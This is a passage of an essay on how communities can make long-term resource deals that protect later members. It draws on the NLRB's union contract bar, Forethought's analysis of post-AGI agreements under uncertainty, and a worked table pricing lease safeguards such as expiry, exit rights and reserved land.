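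A value community could appoint a person or an AI agent to represent only its later members, with power to delay a deal or require a larger majority for it. Its current leaders should not make the appointment, since they would have a reason to choose someone lenient. Future asbestos victims will want money, but what a community's later members will want is harder to predict. Future conservationists, for example, might care more about forests than present ones do, or more about suffering. The representative would therefore do better to preserve later members' choices than to guess which outcome they will prefer.

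### A temporary shield for union contracts

Labour law can protect a deal from challenge for a limited time. For up to three years, a signed union contract blocks petitions for an election to remove or replace the union, under a rule called the contract bar. The NLRB's *SSM Health Saint Louis University Hospital* (2026) restates the current version, which lets workers petition during a 30-day window that opens 90 days before the contract expires, or 120 days before in health care. After that window, petitions are blocked again until the contract expires.

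A lapse in the contract also gives workers a chance to vote out their union. In a case before the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a contract expired in February 2021 and an employee petitioned for an election a month later. The employer and the union agreed on a new contract two days after that, but the election went ahead, and workers voted 203 to 171 against the union.

In the SSM Health case, union members approved a contract in July 2024, and four days later an employee petitioned to remove the union. The contract had placeholders where its start and end dates should have been. The NLRB ruled two to one that without those dates the contract did not block the petition, because workers must be able to tell from the contract itself when they may challenge the union. People hired long after the vote might have no other way to find out. The dissenting member thought the dates were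 easy to establish and that the ruling would destabilise bargaining. The board reached the same result in another case later that month.

The contract bar may not last. The board reviewed it in 2021 and kept it (National Law Review, *Despite Potential Confusion, NLRB Declined to Change Representation Case Contract Bar Doctrine*), but courts now defer less to federal agencies. In *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026), the D.C. Circuit struck down a related rule, which required the new owner of a business to bargain with the existing union for up to a year even if most workers no longer wanted it. The court reasoned that Congress had provided only one such period of protection, the year after a valid election. Eskenazi, in *Court Strikes Down NLRB’s Successor Bar, Delivering Post-Loper Bright Win for Employers*, suggests that other rules the board created,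 which include the contract bar, may now be vulnerable.

A community could copy the published window, so that newcomers could find in any deal the date when members may next challenge it. But the community should not copy the protection for the representative, because members may want to replace an agent they distrust while keeping a deal they like.

### Deals that disappear if everyone waits

Short commitments and long reflection also have a drawback. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some good deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

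In its main example, two great powers are competing to control 10,000 units of future resources, and the loser will keep only 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so a rise from 10 to 100 is worth as much to it as a rise from 100 to 1,000. If p is one side's chance of winning, that side would accept a guaranteed 10⁴ᵖ units instead of competing. At even odds this is just 100 units, so both would much prefer to take 5,000 each. The surplus from a deal is whatever remains after each side has received its minimum:

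10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ − 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾

The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 once one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 879 at 99 percent. Suppose both sides know that tomorrow's news will make one of them the 90 percent favourite. Waiting a day will then reduce the surplus by 3,784 units, whichever side the news favours. Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks over time from any starting odds, as long as both sides update their beliefs rationally on the same information.

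Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists are in a similar position, since the side that knows it will win has no reason to compromise. But the gain from compromise depends on how quickly additional resources lose value for each side. Two groups that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at about 5,000 units and gain almost nothing from splitting the resources.

People can also make deals that depend on what they may later learn about morality. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each have 50 units of resources. There is a 10 percent chance that a certain moral theory will turn out to be correct, in which case each unit will do 100 times as much good in Ava's view. Ben values resources equally either way. He promises her all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it is not. The expected value of Ava's resources rises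 from 545 to about 1,040, and the expected value of Ben's rises from 50 to 50.4. They might let an AI model that both trust decide whether the theory is correct, but once the answer is known, one of them has nothing to gain from the exchange.

Forethought takes seriously the objection that people may come to see an early deal as foolish even given what they knew at the time. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Safeguards could include capping the share of their future resources that people may stake, perhaps at 10 percent, and cancelling the deal if an agreed future AI model judges it badly conceived. With such protections, Forethought cautiously favours allowing some early deals, especially between great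 powers.

The argument is weaker for a community than for Ava and Ben, because an agent would be staking the resources of members who voted no and of people who have not yet joined. It also applies only to deals that depend on uncertainty, and the offer of 4 units of suffering for each unit of nature does not depend on it. If the hundred members took a year to think about the offer, they would risk losing this counterparty and a year of prevented suffering, but they would still have the same reason to trade.

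### What each safeguard does to the price

Suppose the counterparty wants to lease all 100 units of land for forty years. It values each year of use at 20 units of prevented suffering, but it must first spend the equivalent of 200 units on roads and buildings, and it cannot recover that spending. It would therefore give at most 40 × 20 − 200 = 600 units for the lease, or 6 for each unit of land. Both sides think there is a one in four chance that the community will want all the land back after twenty years. The table shows the most the counterparty would give at the start if it cares only about its average gain and does not count on a new lease.

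| Terms | What the counterparty expects | Most it would pay | Per unit leased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty years with no way out | Full use of the land | 600 | 6 |
| Expiry after twenty years | Half as long to use the land | 200 | 2 |
| New talks if the community wants the land back | One chance in four of paying 200 more | 550 | 5.5 |
| Free exit after twenty years | One chance in four of losing 400 | 500 | 5 |
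| Exit if the community pays 400 | No loss | 600 | 6 |
| 20 units reserved for later members | 80 units to use, with the same building costs | 440 | 5.5 |
| Land returned in line with members' values | About 25 units returned after twenty years | 500 | 5 |

Of the protections for newcomers, an expiry date is the easiest to understand. Here it halves the lease but cuts the price by two thirds rather than half, because the counterparty has less time to recover its building costs. Later members could offer a second lease, for which the counterparty might pay up to 400 because the buildings would already exist. Expiry therefore moves much of the income from present members to later ones, which seems fair. Forethought warns that whichever side is stronger when a deal runs out will dictate the new terms, and that both may spend the preceding years competing to be the stronger side.

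A deal can allow new talks before it expires. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. A community could also tie a review to an event that both sides can verify, such as a vote by two thirds of current members. The table assumes that the two sides would split the 400 still at stake. If the counterparty feared harsher demands because it could not take its buildings away, it would pay less at the start unless the deal limited how far the price could rise.

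The value of an exit right depends on the compensation. If the community must pay 400 to leave, the counterparty loses nothing, but later members may never be able to raise the money. If the compensation is 200, the counterparty would pay up to 550 for the lease, and leaving would be a more realistic choice.

Terms that follow members' values are more gradual. After twenty years, the counterparty would return a share of the land equal to the share of members who wanted it back, which the table assumes will be about a quarter. Its average loss is the same as with a free exit, but it no longer risks losing everything, so a cautious counterparty would pay more for these terms. However, the terms would also give the counterparty a reason to influence what members think, or to fill the membership roll with its supporters. An independent auditor should therefore measure values among members who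 joined well before the review.

Reserving land doesn't require predicting what later members will want, and it lowers the price per unit only from 6 to 5.5. Reserving land matters most when the counterparty plans to clear old forest, because an expired lease or a successful exit would return the land without the trees.
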